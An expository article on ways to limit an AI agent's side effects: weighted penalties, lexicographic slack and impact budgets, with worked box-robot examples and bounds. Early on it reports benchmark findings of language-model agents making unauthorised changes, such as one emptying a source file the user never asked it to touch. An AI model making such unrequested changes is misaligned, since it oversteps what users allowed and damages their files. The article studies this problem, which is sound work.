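# Slack, impact budgets and weighted penalties as ways of limiting an agent's side effects

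## Side effects and three rules for limiting them

In research on artificial agents, a side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its assigned task. It is negative if people would object to it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that has to push a box to a new location as quickly as possible. The robot plans with a model that covers everything relevant to speed, such as how the box moves and how long each push takes, but its designers overlooked the effect of pushing a box over a rug. The robot takes a route across a rug and delivers the box on time, but dirties the rug.

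The robot did well at the only thing its objective rewarded, so it has not malfunctioned. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of open research problems, describes the general mechanism with the example of a vase of water in the box's way. If a designer writes an objective for one aspect of a large environment, nothing else counts towards it, and an agent that optimises the objective may cause major disruption elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. A side effect that everyone likes needs no remedy, but Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because people may already have arranged the environment to suit themselves.

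Software agents built on language models have the same problem. In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 coding tasks, each with one automatic test for completion and another for a particular harm. In one task, the agent must use a script to append one file to another and renumber the lines, and a second run must not append the same material again. An agent met that last condition by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to modify. On average, the agents completed 95% of the tasks, but only 37% without causing the harm. Chen and colleagues searched for tasks on which an agent had already both succeeded and done damage, and kept the 150 best-scoring of 1,046, so these figures do not estimate how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

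*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers more ordinary work, though its tasks also contain traps. Eleven models each attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. A good part of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model guessed when it should have asked a question. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

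### Why a designer cannot list every harm

A designer can discourage the robot from knocking over the vase by giving that outcome a negative reward. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a room holds many other things the robot could harm. It might short out an electrical socket or damage a wall, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such possibility in advance.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), gives more specific reasons. Side effects are hard to identify before anyone has watched the agent work. Developers also deploy agents in settings that differ from those they tested, and many harms depend on preferences that vary between people and cultures. In one documented case, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and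 got caught in it. The problem was discovered only after the machines had reached homes in Asia.

One could list the permitted changes instead of the forbidden ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* gives every task a set of authorised changes and counts any other change as a violation, apart from some bookkeeping changes. This is practical for the paper's three office tools and 47 task templates. A household robot changes far more things, most of them harmless, and it is hard to see how anyone could list all the permitted changes.

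Even a complete list of harms would not show how much each one matters relative to the task. If every road to a destination has puddles, a self-driving car has to drive through some of them or not make the trip. If going round the rug took ten times as long, the owner of the box might well accept some dirt. Harms are hard to weigh against the task because the two are measured in different units, such as the cost of cleaning a rug and minutes of delivery time. The three rules differ mainly in how they handle this comparison.

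### Task value and impact

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which an agent plans. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state, called the transition probability, depends only on the current state and the action. For the box-pushing robot, a state might record its position, whether it is pushing the box, and the kind of surface underneath. A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a randomised policy can pick among several at random.

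The task value of a policy π, written V(π), is the expected total task reward the agent collects by following it. Many papers discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t for some γ below 1, but the idea is the same. V* is the highest task value any policy can achieve.

An impact measure is a function that assigns a number to the side effects of an action, a plan or a policy. C(π) is the expected total impact of policy π, with zero for no side effects and higher numbers for worse ones. In the simplest case, people choose the numbers themselves, such as one for a dirty rug and another for a scratched wall. Other measures are designed to work without a list of harms. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), written at DeepMind, presents relative reachability, which is the average loss in how easily the agent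 can reach each state of the environment, compared with a baseline such as the state that inaction would have produced. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents attainable utility preservation, which penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions, compared with doing nothing.

Breaking a vase can raise both numbers, because the agent can no longer reach a state where the vase is intact or satisfy a reward function that rewards an intact vase.

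All three rules take C as given, so any fault in C affects them too. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a cruder measure that tracks only how reachable the baseline state remains. Any irreversible action gives the maximum score, so breaking one vase scores the same as breaking a hundred. Under any of the three rules, an agent using this measure has no reason to stop after breaking one vase.

### What the 2016 paper proposed

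Amodei and colleagues had already considered the main alternatives. They argued that a designer who gives an agent the objective "perform task X" wants something closer to doing the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", or doing it while avoiding side effects "to the extent possible". The first remedy they discuss is an impact regulariser, which penalises change to the environment. They did not want to forbid all impact, so the agent would either prefer ways of reaching its goal that have few side effects or get a limited "budget" of impact.

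These phrases call for different behaviour. With a constraint or a budget, the designer limits harm and the agent must do the task within that limit. "To the extent possible" suggests that the agent secures the task first, then reduces harm as far as the task allows. A penalty limits neither harm nor lost task performance, so a large enough task reward can outweigh any finite amount of damage.

The paper did not work out these differences. It mostly discusses what a regulariser should measure. A penalty on distance from the initial state, for example, would lead an agent to resist every change, including natural changes and those made by other people. Penalising the difference from what would happen under a passive policy is better, though suddenly stopping does not count as passive when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

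Later measures used weighted penalties. Krakovna and colleagues reduce the task reward at every step by β times the deviation from the baseline, and Turner and colleagues reduce it by λ times a rescaled version of their penalty. Krakovna and colleagues also gave a reason for preferring penalties to constraints. If the task is to make an omelette, a constraint that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable forbids breaking eggs, however large the reward. A penalty of the right size lets the agent break the eggs but still deters it from breaking a vase to save a few steps.

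This argument is convincing against absolute prohibitions. It has less force against a budget, which can allow some side effects if the designer knows roughly how much impact the task requires. Turner and colleagues have a different reservation about constraints, which is that we can't assume designers can specify all the relevant ones. That is a serious problem for a list of separate prohibitions, but a single cap on impact doesn't require such a list. The designer needs only a general measure of impact and a number for the limit.

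### The three rules

Choosing between task value and impact is a multi-objective optimisation problem, meaning one with several conflicting goals. Bierlaire's *Multi-objective optimization*, a set of lecture slides from the Swiss technical university EPFL, presents several standard ways to turn such a problem into one or more problems with a single objective each. Three of these methods give the three rules when the goals are high V and low C: a weighted sum, a ranking with tolerances and a set of upper bounds.

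The weighted penalty is the rule that maximises task value minus a fixed weight times impact:

maximise V(π) − λC(π)

The weight λ ≥ 0 is the number of units of task value the designer would give up to avoid one unit of impact. At λ = 0 the agent ignores side effects. Designers often have to find a workable value by trial and error.

Putting the task first leads to a different rule. A lexicographic order is a ranking that compares a first objective and consults a second only among the options that the first leaves open. Applied strictly, with the task as first objective, it leaves open only the policies that achieve V*, and every one of them may go over the rug. Slack, written δ, loosens the order. It is the largest loss of task value, measured from the best achievable, that the designer allows in order to reduce side effects:

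minimise C(π) among policies with V(π) ≥ V* − δ

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) formulates the side-effect problem using slack, which is measured in the units of the task. For the robot, slack is a number of steps, so the owner can set it by deciding how much delay is acceptable, without first deciding how heavily to weigh damage to the rug.

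An impact budget, written B, is an upper limit on total impact, within which the agent maximises task value:

maximise V(π) among policies with C(π) ≤ B

An impact budget turns the agent's problem into a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises one expected total while keeping others within stated limits. Researchers had studied constrained MDPs long before anyone applied them to side effects. The budget is in the same units as the impact measure, so choosing it means deciding how much damage is tolerable. It is also an absolute figure, whereas working out which policies satisfy the slack rule requires knowing V*.

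The amount of slack, the impact budget and the penalty weight all have to come from outside the model. Bierlaire says the same of multi-objective problems in general, where calculation can identify the possible trade-offs but choosing among them requires preferences it does not supply.

### Four plans for one box

A small version of the robot's problem is simple enough to work through all three rules by hand. Delivering the box earns a reward of 20, and each step subtracts 1. The problem is deterministic and has no discounting. The quickest route crosses the rug and soils it badly. A longer route crosses a mat and leaves a lighter mark, and a third, longer still, stays on the bare floor. The robot can also leave the box where it is.

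| Plan | Steps | Task value (V) | Damage (C) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rug route | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mat route | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| Bare-floor route | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Leave the box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The task value of a route is 20 minus its steps, so the rug route has the best achievable value and V* is 10. The damage figures, 10 for a severe side effect and 5 for a mild one, are the penalties from the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues. In those experiments the penalty applies to each push over a surface, while in the table it applies once to the whole route. Damage is measured in its own unit, so the mat's 5 is equivalent to five steps only if somebody decides that it is.

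A plan is Pareto-optimal when no other plan is better on one objective without being worse on another. Leaving the box is not Pareto-optimal, because the bare-floor route also does no damage and has a higher task value, 4. The other three plans are Pareto-optimal among these four. Switching from the rug to the mat reduces task value by 4 and damage by 5. Switching from the mat to the bare floor reduces task value by another 2 and damage by the remaining 5.

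## The weighted penalty and the bounds it gives

The weight λ is an exchange rate between task reward and impact. If the owner of the box sets λ at 0.5, avoiding one unit of damage is worth half a step of delay. The rug route's 10 units of damage then lower its score by 5 points, and the robot picks the plan with the highest score after the penalty.

| Plan | Score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
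| Rug route | 10 − 10λ | 5 | 4 | −10 |
| Mat route | 6 − 5λ | 3.5 | 3 | −4 |
| Bare-floor route | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Leave the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.5 the robot still crosses the rug. Going round on the bare floor gives up 6 units of task value and avoids 10 units of damage, or 0.6 units of task value per unit of damage avoided, so the robot switches to that route once λ passes 0.6. No choice of λ makes the mat route the best plan, which is a known limitation of weighted sums.

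The figure of 0.6 depends on the units. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same positive number leaves the agent's best policy unchanged. If the owner of the box counted time in seconds, at five seconds a step, and rescaled the delivery reward to match, the switch would come at λ = 3. Shrinking the damage scale has a similar effect. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports experiments in which a penalty discourages an exploring agent from entering holes. When the researchers assigned a lower damage value to each hole, they needed a larger penalty parameter to get similar results.

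### Relative reachability with a weight

Written out, the penalised reward that Krakovna and colleagues use at each step is

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, r is the task reward, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation from it, and β plays the part of λ. For relative reachability, the deviation is

d(s_t; s′_t) = average over all states s of max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

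R(x; y) is the reachability of state y from state x. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and something in between if getting there takes time. Taking the maximum with zero counts only losses of reachability, so the agent can't offset a broken vase by opening a door.

Adding up these rewards over a whole run gives V(π) − βC(π), where C is the expected total deviation. The effect of a given β depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the state that would exist had the agent never acted, a broken vase is penalized again at every step until the run ends, so the total penalty for breaking it depends on how many steps remain. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoids this repetition.

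One of the paper's test environments resembles the box problem. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 per move, and a box stands in its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent cannot get it out, while a slightly longer route pushes it aside. The agent took the short route when there was no penalty, but almost always took the longer one with the relative reachability penalty.

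This result depended on a well-chosen β. For each penalty in each environment, the researchers tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best average on a performance score that the agent never saw. The score reflected what the designers wanted, including their preferences about side effects. This is a reasonable way to test whether an impact measure can work, but a designer who had such a score for a real task could use it as the reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show how to find β without one.

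### Two bounds from optimality

Two bounds follow directly from the agent choosing the policy with the highest score, so the common complaint that weights guarantee nothing is wrong if taken literally. Saisubramanian and colleagues, for example, write that methods which combine objectives into one number may offer no performance guarantee for the main task, and in their survey of earlier side-effect methods they credit none with a bounded guarantee.

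Write π_λ for that policy, and suppose that doing nothing has task value V₀ and no impact. The chosen policy scores at least as well as doing nothing:

V(π_λ) − λC(π_λ) ≥ V₀

No policy has a task value above V*, so rearranging gives an upper bound on impact:

C(π_λ) ≤ (V* − V₀) / λ

For each unit of damage, the agent must gain at least λ units of task value over inaction. It can gain at most V* − V₀ in total, so it can do at most (V* − V₀)/λ units of damage.

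The second bound comes from comparing π_λ with a policy π* that achieves V*:

V(π_λ) − λC(π_λ) ≥ V* − λC(π*)

V* − V(π_λ) ≤ λ [C(π*) − C(π_λ)]

The left side of the last line is the task loss, and the brackets hold the impact that the agent saves relative to π*. The agent therefore gives up, on average, at most λ units of task value per unit of impact saved. The saving isn't known before planning, but it cannot exceed C(π*), so the loss is at most λC(π*).

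For the box, V* is 10, V₀ is 0 and C(π*) is 10.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen plan | Rug route | Bare-floor route |
| Bound on damage | 20 | 5 |
| Actual damage | 10 | 0 |
| Bound on task loss, before planning | 5 | 20 |
| Bound on task loss, given the impact saved | 0 | 20 |
| Actual task loss | 0 | 6 |

At λ = 0.5 the damage bound excludes nothing, because even the worst plan does only 10 units of damage. The task loss bound is 5, which excludes taking the bare floor (a loss of 6) and leaving the box (a loss of 10) before anyone has computed a plan. At λ = 2 the damage bound excludes the rug but not the mat, and the task loss bound of 20 excludes nothing.

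No weight λ makes both advance bounds informative here. The damage bound is below 10 only when λ is above 1, and the bound on task loss only when λ is below 1. The product of the two bounds is always (V* − V₀) × C(π*), which is 100 for the box, so tightening one loosens the other by the same factor.

A designer who knows of a better harmless plan can tighten the damage bound by comparing with that plan instead of inaction. The bare-floor route has a task value of 4, so the bound becomes (10 − 4)/λ. At λ = 2 the bound is 3, low enough to exclude the mat as well. The bound falls below 10 once λ passes 0.6, which is also where the robot gives up the rug. But someone has to know, before the robot plans, that a clean route exists and how long it is.

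### What the bounds require

Calculating the damage bound requires V* or a ceiling on it. The owner of the box can set the ceiling at 20 without any planning, because delivery gives a reward of 20 and steps only subtract from it. But using 20 instead of 10 doubles the bound, which then no longer excludes the rug at λ = 2.

Some tasks have no maximum score. If a factory agent earns a point for every paperclip, V* rises with the agent's ability to make paperclips, and so does the damage it can justify at a fixed weight. For this reason, *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017), which uses a weighted penalty for very powerful systems, calls for the task's utility to be bounded. It adds that a score close to the maximum should not be too difficult to reach. A reward that stops at a hundred paperclips would meet both conditions, and the designer would know V* almost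 exactly.

The bound also requires the measure to assign zero impact to inaction. This holds if the measure compares each action with doing nothing at that step. If it compares the world with its starting state, inaction is penalized whenever something changes by itself, and the bound rises by the amount of the penalty. A score of zero does not prove that inaction is safe, since a driver who lets go of the wheel can crash.

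Both bounds assume that the agent finds the best policy for its penalised reward. An agent that learns by trial and error usually only comes close. If its score is ε below the best, the damage bound grows by ε/λ and the bound on task loss by ε. V and C are expected totals, so the damage in a single run can exceed the bound.

### Choosing the weight

The owner can use the damage bound to set λ by choosing a tolerable amount of damage, say 5, and dividing V* − V₀ by it, which gives λ = 2. This is safe but can be far too cautious. Suppose furniture blocks the bare floor, leaving only the rug, the mat and inaction. At λ = 2 the robot leaves the box where it is, even though the mat route does exactly the 5 units of damage the owner would accept. It would take the mat at any weight between 0.8 and 1.2.

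Most designers tune the weight instead. Raising the weight never increases the impact of the policy that the agent selects, so a designer might start with a weight high enough that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this procedure is especially safe. A designer might spend a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing, and the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one.

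This happens in the blocked-floor example if the owner starts at λ = 3 and halves the weight each time. The robot stays put at 3 and 1.5, then crosses the rug at 0.75. The owner of a household robot is left with one dirty rug and can try again with a weight between 0.75 and 1.5. Armstrong and Levinstein have in mind systems for which there may be no second attempt.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reach the same conclusion about tuning in general. A search with any fixed step size might jump from a weight that produces inaction to one that produces unsafe behaviour, and they see the same problem in other common tuning procedures. Too small a weight may fail to prevent side effects, and too large a weight stops the agent from having effects the task needs. They also note that the weight, λ, generally has to convert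 units as well as set priorities.

They describe several ways to interpret the weight λ. One, from Turner and colleagues, treats it loosely as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified. A Bayesian interpretation treats the penalty as prior knowledge and λ as controlling how far the agent may move away from it. In a third, λ is a Lagrange multiplier, the value at which the penalised problem has the same solution as a problem with an explicit limit. These interpretations help explain what λ does, but none gives a value for it. To find the right multiplier, the designer generally has to solve the problem with the limit first.

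Naiff and Goel (2023) argue in *Low-impact agency* that lowering the weight until something goes wrong works only if the designer can tell when it has. A capable agent may foresee long-term effects that people do not, so the designer could leave the safe range without noticing. Naiff and Goel therefore consider how to use a penalty an open problem even when the impact measure is correct.

Researchers who plan with several objectives make similar complaints for more ordinary reasons. Saisubramanian and colleagues rightly object that the units don't match and that tuning the weight takes work. The weight does limit the task loss, but that limit depends on how much impact can be avoided, so an owner who wants the delivery to take at most four extra steps cannot set that limit directly.

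Tuning the weight can take a lot of work, as two machine learning examples in *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) show. In the first, a neural network had to have at least half of its parameters removed, and finding a satisfactory weight took seven complete training runs. In the second, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable weight. Neither requirement concerns side effects, but the weighted sum works the same way. Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability, because lowering a weight relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning.

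Normalisation removes part of the problem. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents in skills that each change a few chosen variables, with a penalty for changing the others. It divides the weight by each variable's range, so that no variable counts for more because its numbers are larger. The researchers still used a weight of 10 for two of their algorithms and 2 for a third. Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. In their small test worlds, reaching the goal ends the run and removes all of that ability, so the step that earns a reward of 1 also incurs a penalty of λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes. With this normalisation, the designer knows where the useful range of weights ends, though in one of the worlds side effects returned when the weight was small.

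*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives the weight from the problem itself in one special setting, where an agent doesn't yet know its true objective and works from the average of the possible ones. At each step, a human reveals the true objective with probability p. Until then, the best policy maximises the average reward minus p/(1 − p) times a penalty, with future rewards discounted more heavily because the objective may be revealed at any step. The penalty is how much less well, in expectation, the agent could pursue the true objective from its current position than if it had followed a default policy such as inaction. The weight rises from about 0.11 when p is 0.1 to 1 when p is 0.5, so an agent that expects to learn its objective sooner should do more to preserve its options.

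Both terms are amounts of expected reward, so no unit conversion is needed. The designer instead has to supply a probability distribution over possible objectives and an estimate of when the correction will come. The result also assumes that the human eventually states the whole objective correctly, at a time the agent's behaviour does not influence. These are strong assumptions, but they are easier to discuss on their merits than a bare λ.

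### The case for weights

Despite these difficulties, weights remain popular, in large part because they are convenient. Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves an ordinary MDP with one reward function, provided the state records whatever the penalty depends on, so any standard planning or learning method can be used. Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error, still converges with their penalty even though the agent learns the quantities in the penalty at the same time. Ramirez and colleagues, who argue against fixed weights for strict requirements, acknowledge the same advantages in deep learning, where a weighted sum fits existing training software and adds little computation per step.

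They also accept that a penalty may describe some problems better than a limit does. If damage should be discouraged but no particular amount separates acceptable from unacceptable, a hard limit imposes a sharp boundary that the problem doesn't have. Scuffs on a floor are probably like this. Less scuffing is always a little better, and the owner may know roughly what it costs to polish out a scuff.

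A weight also gives the agent a reason to reduce impact at every level. Under a budget of 10, the robot crosses the rug and would gain nothing by soiling it less. With a weight of 0.5, it also crosses the rug, but it would take one extra step to avoid three units of damage. It would not take two extra steps to avoid one unit. However, the penalty per unit stays the same, so total damage can keep growing with the amount of work. At λ = 0.5, a robot with a hundred boxes to deliver across a hundred clean rugs would cross and soil every rug.

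## Task first, within a slack: the lexicographic decision process

An owner who wants the delivery to take at most four extra steps can set the slack δ at 4. The best achievable task value for the box is 10, so the robot may use any plan worth at least 6. Of the four plans in the table, only the rug and mat routes qualify, and the robot takes the mat route because it does less damage.

### From strict order to slack

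*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) traces this way of ranking objectives to ordinal dynamic programming. Mitten developed a version in 1974 for plans with a fixed number of steps, and Sobel extended it in 1975 to plans with no fixed end. In 2004 Mouaddib applied a strict lexicographic order to MDPs with several objectives, for robot path planning.

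Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, points out that policies rarely tie exactly on the first objective, so under a strict order the later objectives have almost no effect on which policy is chosen. A robot that follows a strict order will cross the rug even if a one-step detour would save it. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib introduced slack to allow trades like this one.

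The lexicographic MDP has the states, actions and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, plus several reward functions, a slack for each, and a ranking of them that can change with the state. In the main example, a car can drive itself on main roads but not on side streets, and the ranking depends on whether the driver is tired. For an attentive driver, travel time comes first, with a slack of 10 seconds that the planner can use to reach roads where the car drives itself. For a tired driver, avoiding manual driving comes first. On a map of part of Boston, the planner chose direct routes for the attentive driver and, for the tired driver, longer routes on which the car could drive itself.

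The side-effect problem needs only one ranking, with the task first and impact second. Saisubramanian and colleagues use this version of the model.

### Lexicographic value iteration

Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib solve the model with a variant of value iteration, a standard planning method that starts with a guess of each state's value. It replaces each guess with the best total of immediate reward and discounted next-state value available from that state, and repeats this until the values stop changing.

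The planner first solves the task alone, ignoring side effects:

V₁(s) = max over actions a of Q₁(s, a)

Q₁(s, a) is the expected task reward for taking action a in state s, plus γ times the expected value V₁ of the next state. This is the total discounted task reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally for the task afterwards.

The planner then goes through the states and keeps only the actions that cost the task little:

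A₂(s) = all actions a with V₁(s) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η

Here η is the local slack, the largest loss of task value that the agent may accept in a single choice. When η = 0, the agent can choose only among the actions that are best for the task.

Finally, the planner runs value iteration again, this time to minimise impact, and considers only the remaining actions in each state:

C(s) = min over actions a in A₂(s) of [expected impact of a + γ × expected C(s′)]

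where s′ is the next state. If there were a third objective, the planner would filter the actions again, keeping those close to the best on impact.

Each round is ordinary value iteration with fewer actions, so it converges for the usual reasons. When different regions of the state space have different rankings, the proof needs a further assumption about the order in which the regions converge. On road maps of ten American cities, Wray and colleagues found that lexicographic value iteration took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as planning with a weighted sum. For New York, with 3,608 states, it took 16,218 seconds, compared with 14,522 for the weighted sum, and a version for graphics processors took 526 seconds.

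### Why the local losses add up to at most δ

The owner cares about the total loss δ, while the planner applies η to one choice at a time. Let L(s) be the total task value that the agent loses from state s onwards, compared with the best policy. The current choice loses at most η. Any later losses start from the next state, one step further on, so γ discounts them:

L(s) ≤ η + γ × expected L(s′)

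The same inequality holds at the next state and at every state after that. Substituting it repeatedly gives

L(s) ≤ η + γη + γ²η + γ³η + … = η / (1 − γ)

If the planner sets η = (1 − γ)δ, the right-hand side is δ, so the total loss stays within the slack. At γ = 0.95, each choice may lose up to a twentieth of the slack.

This guarantee holds from every state, but it limits the loss only relative to the best task value the planner computed. Wray's dissertation warns that if that value is only approximate, the loss relative to the true optimum can be larger.

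The calculation allows for an agent that uses its full allowance, η, at every step forever, but most tasks end. At γ = 0.95, a 16-step run can use at most 56% of δ.

### A fork where the local rule fails

The local rule also excludes any single choice that uses the whole slack, because δ is larger than (1 − γ)δ whenever γ is above zero. Choosing a route is often such a choice. Suppose the robot stands at a fork between the rug and the bare floor, with γ at 0.95. The discounted task value, measured at the fork, is 10 for the rug and 4 for the bare floor. The owner sets δ at 6, which is exactly enough to allow the bare floor.

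| | Slack applied to the whole run | Local slack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Loss allowed at the fork | 6 | 0.3 |
| Route | Bare floor | Rug |
| Task loss | 6 | 0 |
| Damage | 0 | 10 |

Under the local rule, the robot soils the rug and uses none of the slack. The owner would have to raise δ to 120 before that rule allowed the bare floor, and a guarantee of losing no more than 120 is useless for a delivery that earns 20.

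The problem gets worse as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the allowance at the fork is 0.06. Without discounting, as in the original box problem, it is zero, so the robot follows a strict order again. The local rule works much better when the losses come in small pieces. If the robot could protect each of a series of ornaments by slowing down slightly, losing 0.3 or less each time, it could protect them all.

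Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed in 2015 that the local rule can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the optimum (reported in Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, 2022). At the fork, for example, the robot would still cross the rug if doing so caused 1,000 units of damage instead of 10, because the planner discards the bare floor before it compares damage.

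A designer could choose a larger η directly instead of using the formula. Wray and colleagues allow for this, describing their bound as a worst case that designers can relax in practice. But the test for each action assumes that the agent will do what is best for the task afterwards, and an agent that is minimising damage may not do so.

Suppose furniture blocks the bare floor, and the owner sets η at 4 so that the robot can take the mat. The robot can also wait at the fork for one step. Waiting once and then crossing the rug is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, a loss of only 1.5, so waiting passes the test. After waiting, the robot is in the same state, so waiting passes again. Waiting does no damage, while the mat route does 5 units, so the robot waits forever. Its task value is −20, a loss of 30. Leaving the box for good would lose only 10, but it fails the test because the whole loss comes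 from a single choice.

With δ = 4, the formula gives η = 0.2, so the robot can't wait even once. The factor (1 − γ) therefore protects the task, but it also excludes the mat.

### Where the local rule is still used

Despite these problems, the local rule is still used, mainly because it is easy to compute. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (December 2025) is a recent example. Its algorithm gives first priority to the worst single cost along a route. In each state, it keeps the actions within a small tolerance of the best before moving to the next objective.

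Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, adapted the rule for agents that learn by trial and error in continuous environments. Their method subtracts a penalty from the second objective when an action exceeds the local slack, and subtracts nothing otherwise. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier would also give the agent a bonus for unused slack, which would distort the second objective. They derive how large the penalty's multiplier must be for the agent never to prefer a forbidden action. They tested the method on navigation tasks in simulation and on a real robot.

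### Slack for the whole run

A global slack instead applies to the task value of the whole policy, as in the original slack rule. It limits the expected loss from the start state but doesn't restrict how the agent distributes that loss. At the fork, the robot can use all 6 units on one choice.

A global slack can allow poor performance in rare situations. Suppose one box in ten is heavy, and the robot leaves every heavy box behind. If delivering a heavy box would have been worth 10, the average loss is about 1, well within a slack of 4. Wray's dissertation defines a stricter version that applies the slack from every state. This version forbids leaving the heavy boxes, because a robot that has just found one would lose 10 by leaving it. Wray proves that every policy allowed by the local rule satisfies the stricter version, and that every policy satisfying the stricter version satisfies the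 global slack from the start state.

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed how to solve the global problem exactly, as a series of constrained MDPs. Miura and colleagues describe the procedure for any number of objectives:

1. Find the best task value, V*, with no limit on impact.
2. Minimise impact, with the limit that the task value must be at least V* − δ.
3. If there is another objective, add a limit that keeps impact within its own slack of the minimum just found, and optimise the next objective.

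Each step is a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the objective and constraints are linear. The unknowns are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Task value and impact are both weighted sums of these numbers, so the slack adds one linear constraint. To recover the policy, the planner divides the number for each action in a state by the total for that state, which gives the probability of taking that action there.

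With a global slack, the best action generally depends on where the run began. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) proves that under a strict lexicographic order, one policy can be best from every state, as in an ordinary MDP, and contrasts this with constrained MDPs.

Suppose that before reaching the fork, the robot comes to a carpet. Going around it takes 6 extra steps and avoids 20 units of damage. With a slack of 6 and no discounting, the robot should go around the carpet and then cross the rug. If it started at the fork instead, it should take the bare floor.

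This matters when a robot replans on the way. If it recalculates the best task value at the fork and gives itself a new slack of 6, it will take the bare floor as well and lose 12 in total. To keep the original limit, the software has to subtract the slack already used.

### Randomised policies

The linear programme often mixes several actions in the same state. The box problem has only one decision, so its unknowns are simply the probabilities of the routes. Call them r for the rug, m for the mat and b for the bare floor. Leaving the box drops out because it is not Pareto-optimal. With a slack of 4, the problem is:

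minimise 10r + 5m

subject to 10r + 6m + 4b ≥ 6, with r + m + b = 1 and no negative probabilities

The best solution is r = 1/3, m = 0 and b = 2/3.

| Policy | Expected task value | Expected damage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always the mat | 6 | 5 |
| Bare floor two times in three, rug otherwise | 6 | 3.33 |

Both policies use the full slack, but the randomised one does a third less damage on average. A deterministic robot can't take the bare floor at all with this slack, because that would lose 6. Miura and colleagues give a similar example with two paths and conclude that methods restricted to deterministic policies, including lexicographic value iteration, can miss the optimum.

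The owner may still prefer the mat. Under the randomised policy, two deliveries in three take six extra steps, two more than the slack, and the third soils the rug badly, so the policy meets the owner's terms only on average. This may be fine for a robot that delivers boxes all day, but not if every delivery has a deadline. The comparison also assumes that one severe stain is exactly as bad as two light ones, because the damage figures are 10 and 5. Miura and colleagues note that people may also need to understand what the agent will do, which is another reason to use a deterministic policy.

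But finding the best deterministic policy is much harder. According to Miura and colleagues, Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein showed that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as problems grow. For example, a robot might have many possible detours, each of which takes some extra steps and avoids some damage. Finding the best set of detours that fits within its slack is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem.

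Randomisation makes the detour problem easy. The robot ranks the detours by how much damage they avoid per extra step and takes them in that order until the next one would exceed the remaining slack. It then takes that one with just enough probability to use up what remains. In general, linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time, although the programme can be very large.

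### How much the exact method gains in practice

Miura and colleagues compared policies from the exact method with policies from lexicographic value iteration in three simulated domains:

- a racing car that should finish quickly, change its velocity as little as possible and avoid unsafe places
- a rescue vehicle that should reach a survivor quickly and save fuel
- a hybrid car that should arrive quickly, use little energy and avoid switching its engine on and off

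The two methods differed less than the worst case might suggest. In the rescue domain, small changes in the local slack made time and fuel use jump, while the exact method allowed finer trade-offs between them. On one race track, lexicographic value iteration did not give up time to improve the other objectives, but its results on those objectives were not much worse. On the other two tracks, both methods reached similar values, though they fluctuated more under the local rule.

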